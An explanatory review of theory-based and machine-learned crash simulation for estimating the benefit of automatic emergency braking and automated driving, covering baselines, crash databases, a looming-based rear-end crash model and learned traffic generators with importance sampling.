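# Theory-based and machine-learned crash simulation for assessing driver assistance and automated driving

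## How simulated crashes are used to judge a vehicle safety system

Crash simulation is used to estimate, before a vehicle safety system is in many cars, how many crashes and injuries it would prevent. Developers use the estimates to choose between designs, and policy makers use them to decide what to encourage. Some of these systems are driver assistance systems (ADAS), which warn, brake or steer while a human remains the driver. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), for example, brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. Others are automated driving systems (ADS), which do all the driving within defined conditions, such as on motorways.

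Developers use simulation to assess a safety system before launch partly because crashes are rare. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2024 in its *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*. At that rate, a test fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 12,000 miles a year, would have about one death in seven years, which is too few to compare two braking systems. Milder crashes are more common, but rarity is not the only problem. In *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Wu (2026) points out that safety also depends on weather, traffic, road design and driver behaviour, which are hard to control in a field test.

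### Baseline and treatment

An assessment starts from a narrow question. *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment* (Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2023) gives an example: how many rear-end crashes between cars approaching urban intersections in Europe would automatic emergency braking (AEB) have prevented in a given year if every car had had it? The analyst collects or generates traffic situations that fit the question and simulates them first without the system (the baseline) and then with it (the treatment). Since nothing else changes, the difference between the two sets of runs is the estimated effect of the system.

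Wimmer and colleagues strongly recommend simulating the baseline with the same tool as the treatment runs, even when the situations are real crashes whose outcomes are already recorded. If the recorded outcomes were compared directly with the treatment runs, part of the difference could come from the simulator. For example, if the simulated tyres gripped slightly better than the real ones did, crashes avoided because of the tyre model would be counted as avoided by AEB.

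Severity needs a measure, and the usual one is delta-v, a vehicle's change in speed during the crash. Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*, work it out from the closing speed at impact, the masses of the two vehicles and the conservation of momentum. In the simplest case, where the cars move off together after the impact, the striking car's delta-v is

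closing speed × mass of struck car ÷ (mass of striking car + mass of struck car),

which is half the closing speed when the cars weigh the same.

Take five invented rear-end crashes, equally common, and suppose that AEB changes them like this:

| Crash | Baseline delta-v (km/h) | Treatment delta-v (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | avoided |
| 2 | 9 | avoided |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 21 | 15 |
| 5 | 30 | 27 |

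AEB avoids two of five crashes, so the crash avoidance rate is 40%. The mean delta-v is 16 km/h for all five crashes in the baseline and 17 km/h for the three that remain in the treatment. The mean rose, even though AEB made no crash worse, because the two avoided crashes were the mildest. A fair comparison of severity uses the same three crashes in both conditions, and their mean falls from 22 to 17 km/h. Counting the avoided crashes as zeros would give a treatment mean of 10.2 km/h, but that figure combines avoidance with reduced severity, so a system that prevents a few crashes could look the same as one that makes all of them slightly less severe. The avoidance rate and the severity of the remaining crashes are therefore usually reported separately.

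Studies usually work with probabilities. Bärgman and colleagues make many simulated variants of each reconstructed crash, which they call a seed crash, each with its own probability. If the probabilities of one seed's variants that end in a collision add up to 0.20 without the system and 0.05 with it, the avoidance rate for that seed is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75%. The overall rate is the average across seeds.

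Analysts use an injury risk curve to convert delta-v into expected injuries. For each delta-v, the curve gives the probability that an occupant suffers at least a given level of injury. The levels come from the Abbreviated Injury Scale. MAIS1+ means that a person's worst injury is at least minor, MAIS2+ at least moderate and MAIS3+ at least serious. Multiplying the risk at each delta-v by the share of crashes at that delta-v, and summing the results, gives the expected proportion injured. For 103 German rear-end crashes with a mean delta-v of 17.8 km/h, Bärgman and colleagues obtained 37% at MAIS1+, 4.1% at MAIS2+ and 0.8% at MAIS3+, using curves for frontal impacts. Where such a curve gets steeper as delta-v rises, a 5 km/h reduction prevents more serious injuries at a high delta-v than at a low one, so the whole distribution of delta-v matters as well as its mean.

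A baseline made only of crashes also misses some of the harm a safety system can cause. AEB can brake for no good reason, or so hard that the car behind runs into the vehicle, in situations that would otherwise have ended safely. Wimmer and colleagues want the assessment to include non-collision cases for this reason, and because drivers who get too many needless warnings switch the system off.

### Estimating benefit and searching for failures

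Wu distinguishes two uses of simulation, safety impact assessment and safety assurance, which need different scenarios. Safety impact assessment estimates how a system changes crash frequency, impact speed or injury risk across a population. Safety assurance aims to show that a system behaves safely throughout the conditions it was built for, including rare and difficult ones.

An engineer looking for failures wants the situations most likely to defeat the system, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van at dusk. A failure is worth finding even if the situation is rare. But an average over such cases does not give a useful estimate of the system's benefit, because their share of the collection is unrelated to their share of real crashes. Impact assessment needs a representative set, in which each kind of crash appears about as often as it does on the road or is weighted to correct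 its share. Representativeness is a property of the set as a whole, so a set can contain far too many violent crashes even if every scenario in it is physically plausible.

Impact assessment as Wu defines it also begins only once a conflict is under way. This suits AEB, which acts in the last seconds, better than it suits an ADS, since part of the benefit of a cautious automated driver may be that fewer conflicts arise.

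### Three ways to make a baseline

Two studies of the same system can produce results that can't be compared, even if they use the same driver and vehicle models, because the analysts prepared their baselines differently. Carmakers, suppliers and research institutes formed the P.E.A.R.S. initiative (Prospective Effectiveness Assessment for Road Safety) in 2012 to harmonise assessment methods. Wimmer and colleagues, all members of the initiative, sort baselines into approaches A, B and C.

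Approach A replays real events unaltered. Each road user follows the original path, so the simulation needs no elaborate driver model. A French study of AEB for pedestrians used this approach on crashes from 2011 in which the front of a car struck a pedestrian. Its weighted sample contained 197 people killed, 1,863 severely injured and 3,103 slightly injured. The cases are realistic, but the database limits their number, and crash reconstructions often cover only the last five seconds before the crash. Investigators also struggle to establish a driver's state of mind afterwards, and the effect of an assistance system often depends on it.

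Approach B modifies real events. The analyst may fill in a missing speed, fit an older car with modern stability control, or vary uncertain values. One German project began with police reports that recorded no speeds. It gave each of the two road users three possible driving speeds, three collision speeds and three decelerations, which makes up to 729 variants per crash, and kept those that still ended in a collision. This extends scarce data, but less than the number of variants suggests, because all the variants of an unusual crash still derive from that one crash. If the analyst changes how a driver reacts, replaying the original path no longer works and the simulation needs a driver model.

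In approach C, the analyst builds synthetic cases from estimated distributions of variables such as speed, following distance and braking, rather than from individual events. Sometimes a few typical cases are enough, as in a proposal for consumer tests of AEB with cyclists. More often the analyst generates a very large number, either by sampling directly or by simulating traffic with modelled drivers and pedestrians. Most simulated encounters end harmlessly, so many are needed. One study of a pedestrian protection system ran 18 million road crossings for the baseline and 100 million for the treatment. The two sets need not match case by case, as long as each is large enough to give a stable result. This approach lets the analyst choose how long each case lasts, include surrounding traffic and observe false alarms. However, there is no original crash to check against, so realism depends heavily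 on the behaviour models, and Wimmer and colleagues expect approach C to need more validation than A or B.

The scheme does not correspond neatly to the dispute between causal models and machine learning. Bärgman and colleagues apply a causal model to modified real crashes, which is approach B. Either a causal or a learned model can drive simulated traffic under approach C. The European L3Pilot project used both B and C to assess a single motorway system.

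### Where the crashes come from

All three approaches depend on records of real driving and real crashes, and three collections recur in this field.

SHRP2, a study under the second Strategic Highway Research Program, fitted cameras, radar and accelerometers to the cars of about 3,400 American participants and recorded their everyday driving from 2010 to 2013. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes in 5.5 million trip files, while *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* reports more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes. Any contact that measurably transfers kinetic energy counts as a crash, and the mildest of the four severity levels includes tyres clipping a kerb. The data are especially valuable because they include video of the driver's face, which shows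 where the driver was looking, and thousands of samples of normal driving for comparison. However, they contain few severe crashes and very little information about the drivers of the other vehicles.

Investigators for GIDAS, the German In-Depth Accident Study, document about 2,000 accidents a year at the scene, according to *Accident research* by BASt, the federal highway research institute that co-founded the study. *Expansion of GIDAS Sample Data* states that the study includes only police-recorded accidents with personal injury that happen in the Hannover and Dresden areas during the investigators' shifts. The data therefore exclude crashes that only damage property. They also miss some minor injuries. VUFO, the Dresden accident research institute, explains that people who see a doctor hours or days later rarely enter the sample, and analysts usually weight the data to compensate. The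 valuable part for simulation is the Pre-Crash Matrix (PCM), which holds the reconstructed paths of up to two road users over the last five seconds before the crash. These paths are expert estimates, and Bärgman and colleagues warn that the initial speeds and the timing and strength of braking rest largely on assumptions. Of the cases Volvo had bought for 2008 to 2022, only the 103 rear-end crashes mentioned above met these researchers' criteria, which included daylight or twilight and no steering to avoid the crash.

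CISS, the Crash Investigation Sampling System, is NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. In 2024 its technicians investigated 5,290 crashes at 40 sites, representing about 2.9 million nationwide, according to NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025). A crash qualifies if at least one passenger vehicle was towed, and since 2024 also if it killed or injured someone outside a motor vehicle, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Unlike GIDAS, CISS therefore includes many crashes without injury, which made up 55% of the tow-away crashes in 2024. Some of the cars carry an event data recorder, which stores speed over the five seconds before impact, so analysts can use measured speeds instead of reconstructed ones like those in GIDAS. Such recordings are few and coarse. Among 1,125 rear-end crashes in CISS, Wu found 113 with data from both vehicles, and only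 0.4% of cases had five or more readings per second. A car braking at 6 m/s² loses more than 20 km/h between readings one second apart, and the readings don't show exactly when the driver began to brake.

### Two positions

Because crash records are sparse and unbalanced, researchers have to generate crashes, but they disagree about how. Some build them from causes. A crash-causation model takes mechanisms that earlier research has linked to crashes, such as glances away from the road, short following distances, weak braking and sleepiness, and simulates what happens when they coincide with a braking or stationary car ahead. Bärgman and colleagues left their rear-end crash model untuned, meaning that they took its parameters from separate evidence about drivers and did not adjust them to match crash data. An analyst can inspect every step of such a model, see why a system prevented one crash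 and missed another, and change a single cause while holding the rest fixed. Bärgman and colleagues consider machine-learning methods much less transparent. Another argument for leaving a model untuned is that, if it still produces crashes of realistic severity, this is better evidence for its mechanisms than a close match achieved by fitting.

The other approach uses a learned generator, a machine-learning model that produces traffic behaviour or crashes from driving and crash records, without anyone listing the causes in advance. Its main advantage is that it can capture causes that such a list would leave out. Bärgman and colleagues acknowledge that their model contains only a fraction of the possible causes, though they expect it to represent the vast majority of rear-end crashes on highways. They add that other types of crash need their own causal studies and driver-response models.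 For a busy intersection, where drivers, cyclists and pedestrians all react to one another, this would require a great deal of research before the first simulation, whereas a generator can learn the interactions from recordings. This is most useful for assessing an ADS, because its behaviour both affects and depends on the traffic around it. However, Wu observes that simulated traffic built on everyday driving data may fail to reproduce the abrupt manoeuvres that come before severe crashes, because the data contain so few of them.

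Proponents of theory-based and machine-learned crash simulation disagree about whether an analyst can trace a safety estimate back to its causes, whether the simulated crashes are suitable for assessing a specific system such as automatic emergency braking (AEB), and what validation those crashes need before anyone relies on the result.

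## A rear-end crash model built from known causes

The rear-end crash model that Bärgman and colleagues published in 2024 is the best example of the theory-based position. Its four causes of crashes are glances away from the road, following too closely, braking less hard than the car and the road allow, and not responding at all, as when the driver is asleep. The researchers start from real crashes, keep the motion of the car in front, replace the behaviour of the driver behind, and calculate whether the cars collide and how hard.

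The researchers did not tune the model, so the argument for it depends on separate evidence for its parts, mainly from two lines of research.

### Simulating a different glance

Statistics can show that drivers who look away crash more often, but not whether a particular crash would have happened anyway. In *How does glance behavior influence crash and injury risk?*, Bärgman, Lisovskaja and colleagues (2015) approached that problem with counterfactual simulation, which re-runs a traffic event with one thing changed. They used 37 crashes and 186 near-crashes in which a driver closed in on a vehicle ahead, all from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving.

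They first removed any evasive action, so that the simulated car kept its speed from the moment the driver visibly reacted in the video. They then simulated hard braking, at a constant 8 m/s², from each possible starting time. This gave the latest moment in each event when braking this hard could start and still prevent the crash.

The researchers estimated how often a driver would miss that moment by using the glances of drivers in ordinary traffic. They assumed that the conflict could arise at any point during a glance, and added 0.4 s for the driver to respond after looking back. The crash probability of an event is the total probability of all delays that are too long.

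With ordinary glances, this probability averaged 2.0% for the actual crashes and 1.7% for the near-crashes, a difference that was not statistically significant. That fits the idea that a crash is often a near-crash in which the driver happened to look away at the wrong moment, although with only 37 crashes the researchers could have missed a real difference.

Bärgman and colleagues also ran the events with the glances of drivers tuning a radio by hand, who look at the road about 30% of the time instead of 80%. The average crash probability over all 223 events rose from 1.8% to 8.0%. This probably exaggerates the danger of radio tuning. They cite two analyses of real driving, one of which found that radio tuning roughly doubled the odds of a crash or near-crash, while the other found that it halved them. They think the likely explanation is that drivers wait for a quiet moment before reaching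 for the radio and may leave more room to the car in front. The simulation places a glance across the critical moment regardless, so it can be used to estimate how dangerous a badly timed glance is, but not how often drivers make one.

In 2017, Bärgman, Boda and Dozza applied the same kind of simulation to 34 SHRP2 crashes and found that the estimated benefit of a collision warning depended greatly on the type of driver model. The rule for when and why a driver brakes therefore needs good evidence.

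### When drivers start to brake

*A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control* (2017) describes the traditional rule for simulating how a driver brakes. The driver notices a sudden sign of danger, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and then brakes in a predetermined way after a reaction time drawn from a probability distribution.

Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, compared this account with recordings of real emergencies, mostly from SHRP2 but also from commercial fleets of cars, trucks and buses. They could time the braking in 264 crashes and near-crashes. For each, they examined the period after the driver's last glance away, or the last six seconds or so if the driver had not looked away. The lead vehicle's brake lights were on for that whole period in 155 events and never came on in 19. That left 90 events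 in which the driver could have reacted to the lights coming on. In most of these, the driver braked more than a second later, sometimes five or six seconds later.

Looming explained the timing much better. As a driver closes in on a car, its image grows, slowly at first and then very fast. Looming, or inverse tau, is the growth rate of the lead car's visual angle divided by the angle itself. A car of width W at distance d takes up an angle of about W/d. If the gap shrinks at speed v, the angle grows at about W·v/d², and dividing one by the other leaves

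looming ≈ v/d,

or closing speed divided by gap. The width of the car cancels out. A value of 0.2 per second means that the cars would meet in five seconds if neither changed speed.

That value was a fairly sharp boundary. In 142 events, looming had already passed 0.2 per second when the driver looked back at the road. In all but one, the driver began braking within a second of looking back, and the average delay was 0.42 s. Drivers responded faster in more urgent situations. In the other 122 events, the driver was watching the road as looming reached the threshold. The timing varied more in these events, with 66% of drivers beginning to brake within a second after that moment, 16% before it and 18% more than a second after it.

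The recordings contain only crashes and near-crashes, so they leave out drivers who braked early and avoided trouble, and this selection could have produced the threshold. Markkula and colleagues accept that selection may distort the distribution, but they give two reasons to think it does not create the pattern. First, missing early responses would explain why few drivers braked before the threshold, but not why so many braked soon after it. Second, they used their timing pattern to predict average reaction times in four driving-simulator studies, where every driver's response counts. The predictions accounted for 73% of the variation between the averages, which ranged from about one to three seconds depending on how quickly the situation became dangerous. The second reason is stronger because it uses data without the suspected bias.

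A threshold summarises drivers' behaviour but doesn't explain why they respond at 0.2 per second, later than they typically do in routine driving, or why attentive drivers differ so much. Markkula and colleagues favour a theory in which the brain accumulates evidence for and against braking until there is enough to act. Looming is evidence for braking, and a car in front signalling to leave the motorway is evidence against it. In some of the recordings with very late braking, the car ahead had signalled to leave and then stopped in the lane. The 2024 crash model uses the simpler threshold.

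### The parts of the 2024 model

Bärgman and colleagues combined these findings with data on glances and braking. They assembled the model from the following parts.

| Part | Value in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Glances away from the road | up to 6.7 s; eyes on the road about 80% of the time | 4,604 glances in 1,791 short stretches of ordinary SHRP2 driving |
| Looming threshold | 0.2 per second | Markkula and colleagues |
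| Delay between looking back and braking | 0.5 s | Markkula and colleagues, who found an average of 0.42 s |
| Maximum deceleration | six levels, 1.5 m/s² apart | 45 rear-end crashes in SHRP2 |
| Drivers who never respond | 10% of crashes | published estimates between 6.6% and 20% |

The seed crashes are the 103 German rear-end crashes from GIDAS, all on roads with speed limits above 50 km/h and away from junctions and slip roads. The model therefore applies American glance and braking data to German crashes. For each seed crash, the procedure is as follows.

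1. Keep the lead car's reconstructed path.
2. Remove the following driver's evasive manoeuvre, so that the car continues at constant speed.
3. Find the moment when looming reaches 0.2 per second.
4. Keep the driver's eyes off the road for a chosen time beyond that moment, or for no time at all if the driver is attentive.
5. Start braking 0.5 s after the eyes return, and increase it to a chosen maximum deceleration.
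6. If the cars collide, calculate delta-v.
7. Repeat for every combination of glance and deceleration.

The main simplification is in step 4, where the researchers assume that only the glance in progress at the threshold matters. A driver who looks back at the road earlier will begin to respond by the threshold, and a driver who has already seen strong looming will not look away again. The recordings support this rule well for drivers who look back late. They support it less well for attentive drivers, because the simulated driver always brakes half a second after the threshold, whereas 18% of the attentive drivers in the recordings took more than a second. The model thus leaves out some crashes in which a driver watched the road but misjudged what the other car would do.

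The simulation also increases braking at one fixed rate, about 23 m/s³, although Markkula and colleagues found that drivers increase it faster in more urgent situations. In *Corrigendum to "A farewell to brake reaction times?"* (2019), Markkula, Engström and colleagues corrected the unit of their measured rates from m/s³ to g per second, a unit almost ten times larger. Their conclusions did not change.

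### A worked example

Suppose a driver approaches a slower car at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and the slower car keeps a constant speed. Looming reaches 0.2 per second when the gap is 50 m, since 10/50 = 0.2. At that moment the driver is looking at a phone and keeps looking at it for another 4 s, during which the gap shrinks by 40 m. The gap shrinks by another 5 m during the 0.5 s the driver takes to respond, which leaves 5 m when braking starts.

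If the driver brakes at 6 m/s², the closing speed at impact follows from the usual formula for constant deceleration:

√(10² − 2 × 6 × 5) = √40 ≈ 6.3 m/s.

For cars of equal mass, the striking car's delta-v is half of that, or about 11 km/h. In the model, braking takes a quarter of a second to build up to 6 m/s², and including this build-up raises delta-v to about 13 km/h.

Changing the glance or the braking changes the result, as the following values show. They again ignore the build-up.

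| Time looking away beyond the threshold | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s | 8 km/h | avoided | avoided |
| 4.0 s | 14 km/h | 11 km/h | 8 km/h |
| 4.5 s | 18 km/h | 18 km/h | 18 km/h |

After 3.5 s, the driver's braking determines whether the cars crash, but after 4.5 s it makes no difference because they collide just as braking begins. Most of the simulated crashes therefore have no single cause. A long glance and weak braking can together cause a crash that neither would cause alone.

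An attentive driver would avoid this crash easily, since braking at little more than 1 m/s² would be enough. Attentive drivers crash in the model when they follow too closely. Suppose two cars are travelling at 72 km/h, 8 m apart, and the one in front suddenly brakes at 8 m/s². Looming reaches the threshold after 0.2 s, and half a second later the driver behind brakes at 6 m/s². The cars still collide, with a delta-v of about 13 km/h. With a gap of 35 m, the same response would barely prevent the collision. The seed crashes already contain short gaps, so the researchers did not need to program close following separately. They only had to include drivers who are looking at the road, who account for about 80% of the probability.

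### From glances to overshot glances

The recordings contain whole glances, but the simulation uses the part of a glance that extends past the threshold, which Bärgman and colleagues call the overshot. They calculate overshots from whole glances by assuming that the critical moment is equally likely to fall anywhere within a glance.

They work in steps of 0.1 s. A glance of 0.4 s can extend 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 s past the threshold, each with a probability of one quarter. A glance of 0.2 s can extend past it by 0.1 or 0.2 s, each with a probability of one half. If pₙ is the probability that the glance in progress lasts n steps, then the probability of an overshot of k steps is

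pₖ/k + pₖ₊₁/(k+1) + pₖ₊₂/(k+2) + …

In an invented example, the glance in progress is equally likely to last 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 s. The probability of an overshot of 0.1 s is 52%, because a glance of any of these lengths can produce it. The probabilities of overshots of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 s are 27%, 15% and 6%. Long overshots are rarer than long glances because a long glance produces one only if it begins just before the threshold.

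The conversion also saves computing time. For the four glance lengths in this example, it reduces the number of simulations from ten (one for each possible position of each glance) to four (one for each overshot). For the SHRP2 glances, it reduced the number by a factor of about 30.

Even so, the full calculation is large: the glance data fill 67 steps of 0.1 s and there are six levels of deceleration, so each seed has 67 × 6 = 402 combinations and the 103 seeds have 41,406 in total. Many of these don't need a separate simulation. If a driver who looks away for 3 s avoids the crash, so does one who looks away for 2 s and brakes equally hard. If two successive glance lengths lead to collisions at the same speed, braking no longer makes a difference, and all longer glances give the same result. Using these shortcuts, the researchers ran 16,278 simulations and filled in the remaining results.

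### Giving each seed its proper weight

Every seed produced some crashes, but the highest crash probability was about 21,000 times the lowest. In the most dangerous seeds, many common combinations of glance and braking led to a collision, while in the least dangerous seed only the longest glance combined with the weakest braking did.

If the researchers had pooled all the simulated crashes with their raw probabilities, a few dangerous seeds would have produced nearly the whole result. But each seed stands for one real crash. Dangerous situations end in crashes more often, so they are already common in a crash database, and giving them extra weight for their high crash probability would count the danger twice.

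The researchers therefore divide the probability of each simulated crash by q, the total crash probability of its seed. If one seed has a q of 0.20 and another has a q of 0.002, their weights (1/q) are 5 and 500, and each seed contributes a total of 1 (5 × 0.20 = 500 × 0.002 = 1).

This instead gives a few very unlikely simulated crashes too much influence. The second seed now contributes as much as the first through only those crashes, and because their delta-vs are usually similar, they can produce a spike in the overall distribution. To keep any single unlikely crash from having much influence on the result, the researchers lower weights above the 95th percentile to that percentile and raise weights below the 5th percentile to the 5th. The seeds then no longer contribute equally; if the upper limit were 100, the second seed in the example would contribute 0.2 instead of 1.

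The probabilities and weights change the results greatly. In the raw grid, 72.6% of the crashes happen at full speed, with no braking before impact, because the grid contains as many very long overshots as short ones. After weighting, the share is 3.7%.

The last of the four causes is a driver who never responds. The researchers simulate each seed once with no braking and mix the results with the other crashes so that these results make up 10% of the total. This is the only cause whose share they set directly. The shares of the other three follow from the glances, the braking and the gaps in the seed crashes.

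### The brake-light model

For comparison, Bärgman and colleagues built a simpler, traditional model that does not include glances. The driver starts braking one reaction time after the lead car begins to brake. Reaction times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 1.275 s and a maximum of 5 s. The seed crashes and maximum decelerations are the same as in the main model, so differences in the results come mainly from the rule for when drivers brake.

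This rule fails in the worked example of the slower car. The car in front never brakes, so its brake lights never come on and the reaction time has no starting point. Depending on an arbitrary programming choice, the simulated driver would either never brake or, if the lead car is stationary from the start, brake fully as soon as the simulation begins. The researchers therefore excluded the 35 of the 103 seeds in which the lead car was stationary or did not brake. The looming rule still works in these cases because it needs only a shrinking distance.

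The brake-light model also has trouble with some of the other 68 seeds. In one, the lead car's brake lights come on only shortly before the crash. The simulated driver ignores the shrinking gap until then, so most of the simulated crashes happen at full speed. Over all the seeds, 56.7% of the weighted crashes happen at full speed, compared with 3.7% in the main model before the non-responding drivers are added. The brake-light model's crashes are also considerably more severe than those in GIDAS.

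The comparison supports looming over brake lights as the trigger for braking. It is weaker evidence for the four causes as a whole, because the brake-light model is easy to outperform. Bärgman and colleagues suggest that a version triggered by the time left before collision might be more useful. It would work even when the lead car never brakes, and would better test how much the glances add.

### Limits of the model

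The model covers only rear-end crashes between cars, and none of its numbers would necessarily carry over to another type of crash.

For rear-end crashes, the model's most doubtful assumption is that glances away from the road don't depend on the traffic situation. It draws glances from the same distribution whether the car in front is 10 m or 60 m away, but drivers seem to be more careful when they follow closely. Bärgman and colleagues cite research indicating that drivers in China, where gaps are typically short, keep their eyes on the road much more than drivers in the United States, and expect the same difference between close and distant following within one country. The model therefore probably gives drivers who follow closely too many long glances.

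The assumption is easier to defend when the lead car brakes without warning, since the driver behind could not have known it was a bad moment to look away. It is harder to defend in the worked example. The longest glance in the data is 6.7 s, so a driver who looks away for 4 s beyond the threshold must have begun the glance no more than 2.7 s before it, when the slower car was at most 77 m ahead and the gap was already closing at 10 m/s. Drivers rarely look away while closing in on another car, as Bärgman and colleagues noted in 2015. The 2024 model also assumes that a driver who looks away takes in nothing from the road, but a driver glancing at the speedometer may notice the car ahead growing larger at the edge of vision and respond sooner.

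The model's maximum decelerations come from 45 crashes in SHRP2, where most crashes happened at low speed, and drivers may brake differently in severe crashes. The model also assumes perfect visibility whenever the driver looks ahead, so it does not explicitly account for fog or a low sun.

The looming threshold and the response time have little effect on the average severity of the simulated crashes. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 per second changed the mean delta-v by only 0.49 km/h, and lengthening the response time from 0.5 to 0.8 s changed it by 0.38 km/h. Replacing the SHRP2 glances with a Swedish set that had no glances longer than 2.6 s lowered the mean delta-v by 1.4 km/h, so the rare long glances have more influence on it than either setting. However, the higher threshold increased the number of simulated crashes by about a quarter, from 28,697 to 36,105. In the 2015 simulations,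 the estimated risk of serious injury more than doubled when Bärgman and colleagues moved the starting point for glances from 0.1 to 0.2 per second. The choice of threshold therefore matters more for estimating how many crashes a system prevents than the small change in delta-v suggests.

The share of each cause is also uncertain, especially for drivers who never respond. The 10% in the model mainly represents sleepiness, but it also has to cover heart attacks, seizures and anything else that stops a driver from reacting. These drivers have a mean delta-v of 27.0 km/h in the simulations, compared with 13.6 km/h for all crashes, which implies about 12.1 km/h for drivers who do respond. The overall mean would be 13.1 km/h if the share were 6.6%, the lowest published estimate, and 15.1 km/h if it were 20%, the highest. This range is wider than the one produced by changing the threshold, response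 time or glance data.

Non-responding drivers also make the model harder to extend to continuous traffic. The researchers can leave out the braking in a reconstructed crash, but to simulate an hour on a motorway, they would have to decide when a driver falls asleep, for how long, and what the car does in the meantime. The 2024 model has no rules for this.

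## Crash generators learned from driving and crash data

Recordings give a learned generator much of the driver behavior that the rear-end model has no rules for, such as when drivers change lanes, how small a gap they accept at a roundabout, and what they do when two of them both think they have priority.

Many of these patterns involve several road users. In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a lane change in dense traffic that makes the cars behind brake and then speed up, sending stop-and-go waves back along the road. They also note that drivers faced with a sudden obstacle may brake, swerve or freeze, depending on their skill, attention and the surrounding traffic. Existing simulators usually vary physical conditions independently, so a combination such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility doesn't occur at a realistic rate. A generator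 trained on enough real driving could reproduce such combinations.

Learned traffic can also react to the vehicle under test. In a replayed crash, the car behind follows its recorded path even if AEB stops the car in front much earlier. In learned traffic, each simulated driver's next movement depends on what the tested vehicle has just done, so the car behind can brake too, or run into the tested vehicle. Some learned models also take the road map as an input, so an analyst can simulate an intersection where nobody has recorded traffic.

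Everyday driving recordings contain few crashes, so researchers simulate them in one of two ways. Some simulate ordinary traffic and try to match the real crash rate. Others steer the simulation towards a crash, which produces far more crashes for the same computing time, but then the analyst usually doesn't know how common each crash would be in real traffic.

### Ordinary traffic with a realistic crash rate

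In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) built NeuralNDE, a simulation of a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Roadside sensors had recorded the position and heading of every vehicle there 2.5 times a second.

The core of NeuralNDE is a Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, with vehicles in place of words. It uses the movement of all the vehicles over the last 2 s to predict a probability distribution for where each will go next. Training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the movements that drivers actually made. A second network learns to tell simulated paths from recorded ones, and the Transformer is penalised when the difference is easy to detect. This helps prevent small errors from building up until cars leave the road.

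At each step, the program samples a movement for each vehicle and advances the traffic by 0.4 s. The simulated traffic looks like ordinary driving but has far too many crashes. The training data include few close encounters, and a small position error that would be harmless on an open road causes a collision when two cars are a metre apart.

Yan and colleagues therefore added a check. If the next movements would make two vehicles overlap, the program usually corrects them with a network that imitates a simple physical rule, a force pushing the two vehicles apart. Occasionally it lets the crash happen. The researchers adjust the probability of letting it happen until the simulated crash rate matches the real one:

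new probability = old probability × real crash rate ÷ simulated crash rate.

If a probability of 0.10 gives four times as many crashes as it should, for example, the next value to try is 0.025. Each type of crash then gets its own probability. If sideswipes make up 20% of the simulated crashes but 40% of the real ones, the probability for sideswipes doubles.

After about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km driven in the roundabout, compared with 1.21 in reality. This match is limited evidence of realism, because the researchers fitted both the crash rate and the mix of crash types. Crash severity and the timing of near-misses are better tests, since the calibration did not target them directly, and both came close to the real distributions. But the crash data come from a single roundabout. Also, a random draw in the last 0.4 s determines whether a conflict ends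 in a crash, whereas in the rear-end model the cause would be a long glance or weak braking.

### Speeding up the search for rare crashes

Even with a realistic crash rate, most of the simulated driving is uneventful. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), simulated an automated vehicle on a two-lane highway in 400 m runs. In natural traffic it crashed about once in 6.3 million runs, so they would have needed 190 million runs to estimate its crash rate to within 30%.

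Their solution is to make the surrounding vehicles behave dangerously more often than they really do, and to correct for this afterwards. Statisticians call it importance sampling. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the surrounding vehicles' manoeuvres in natural traffic ÷ probability of the same manoeuvres in the test.

The crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that end in a crash, divided by the number of all runs.

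Suppose that in natural traffic a car cuts in sharply in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and that the tested vehicle crashes in half of these cases. Its true crash rate is 1 in 20,000. In the test, the analyst makes cars cut in sharply in 1 of 10 encounters. A thousand encounters then produce 100 sharp cut-ins and 50 crashes, a raw crash rate of 5%. But each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001, so the 50 crashes count as 0.05 of a crash. Dividing by 1,000 encounters gives the true rate of 1 in 20,000. The test needs far fewer encounters to estimate this rate than natural traffic would.

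If a run contains several altered manoeuvres, the analyst multiplies their ratios. The method works only if every manoeuvre that can lead to a crash in natural traffic has some probability of occurring in the test. For example, if the car in front never brakes sharply in the test, the estimate leaves out the crashes that sharp braking causes, and weighting the runs cannot correct for this.

The difficult part is choosing when a vehicle should do something dangerous. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) describes an earlier version that used handcrafted rules. The 2023 version used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward was higher when the weighted crash rate was more precise.

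Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because almost nothing that happens in traffic affects whether a crash occurs. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data, which is why they call the method dense. They demonstrated it on an easier task, where the network only had to make the tested vehicle crash as often as possible. The network learned to do this when they removed 99.3% of the time steps, but not when they trained it on all of them.

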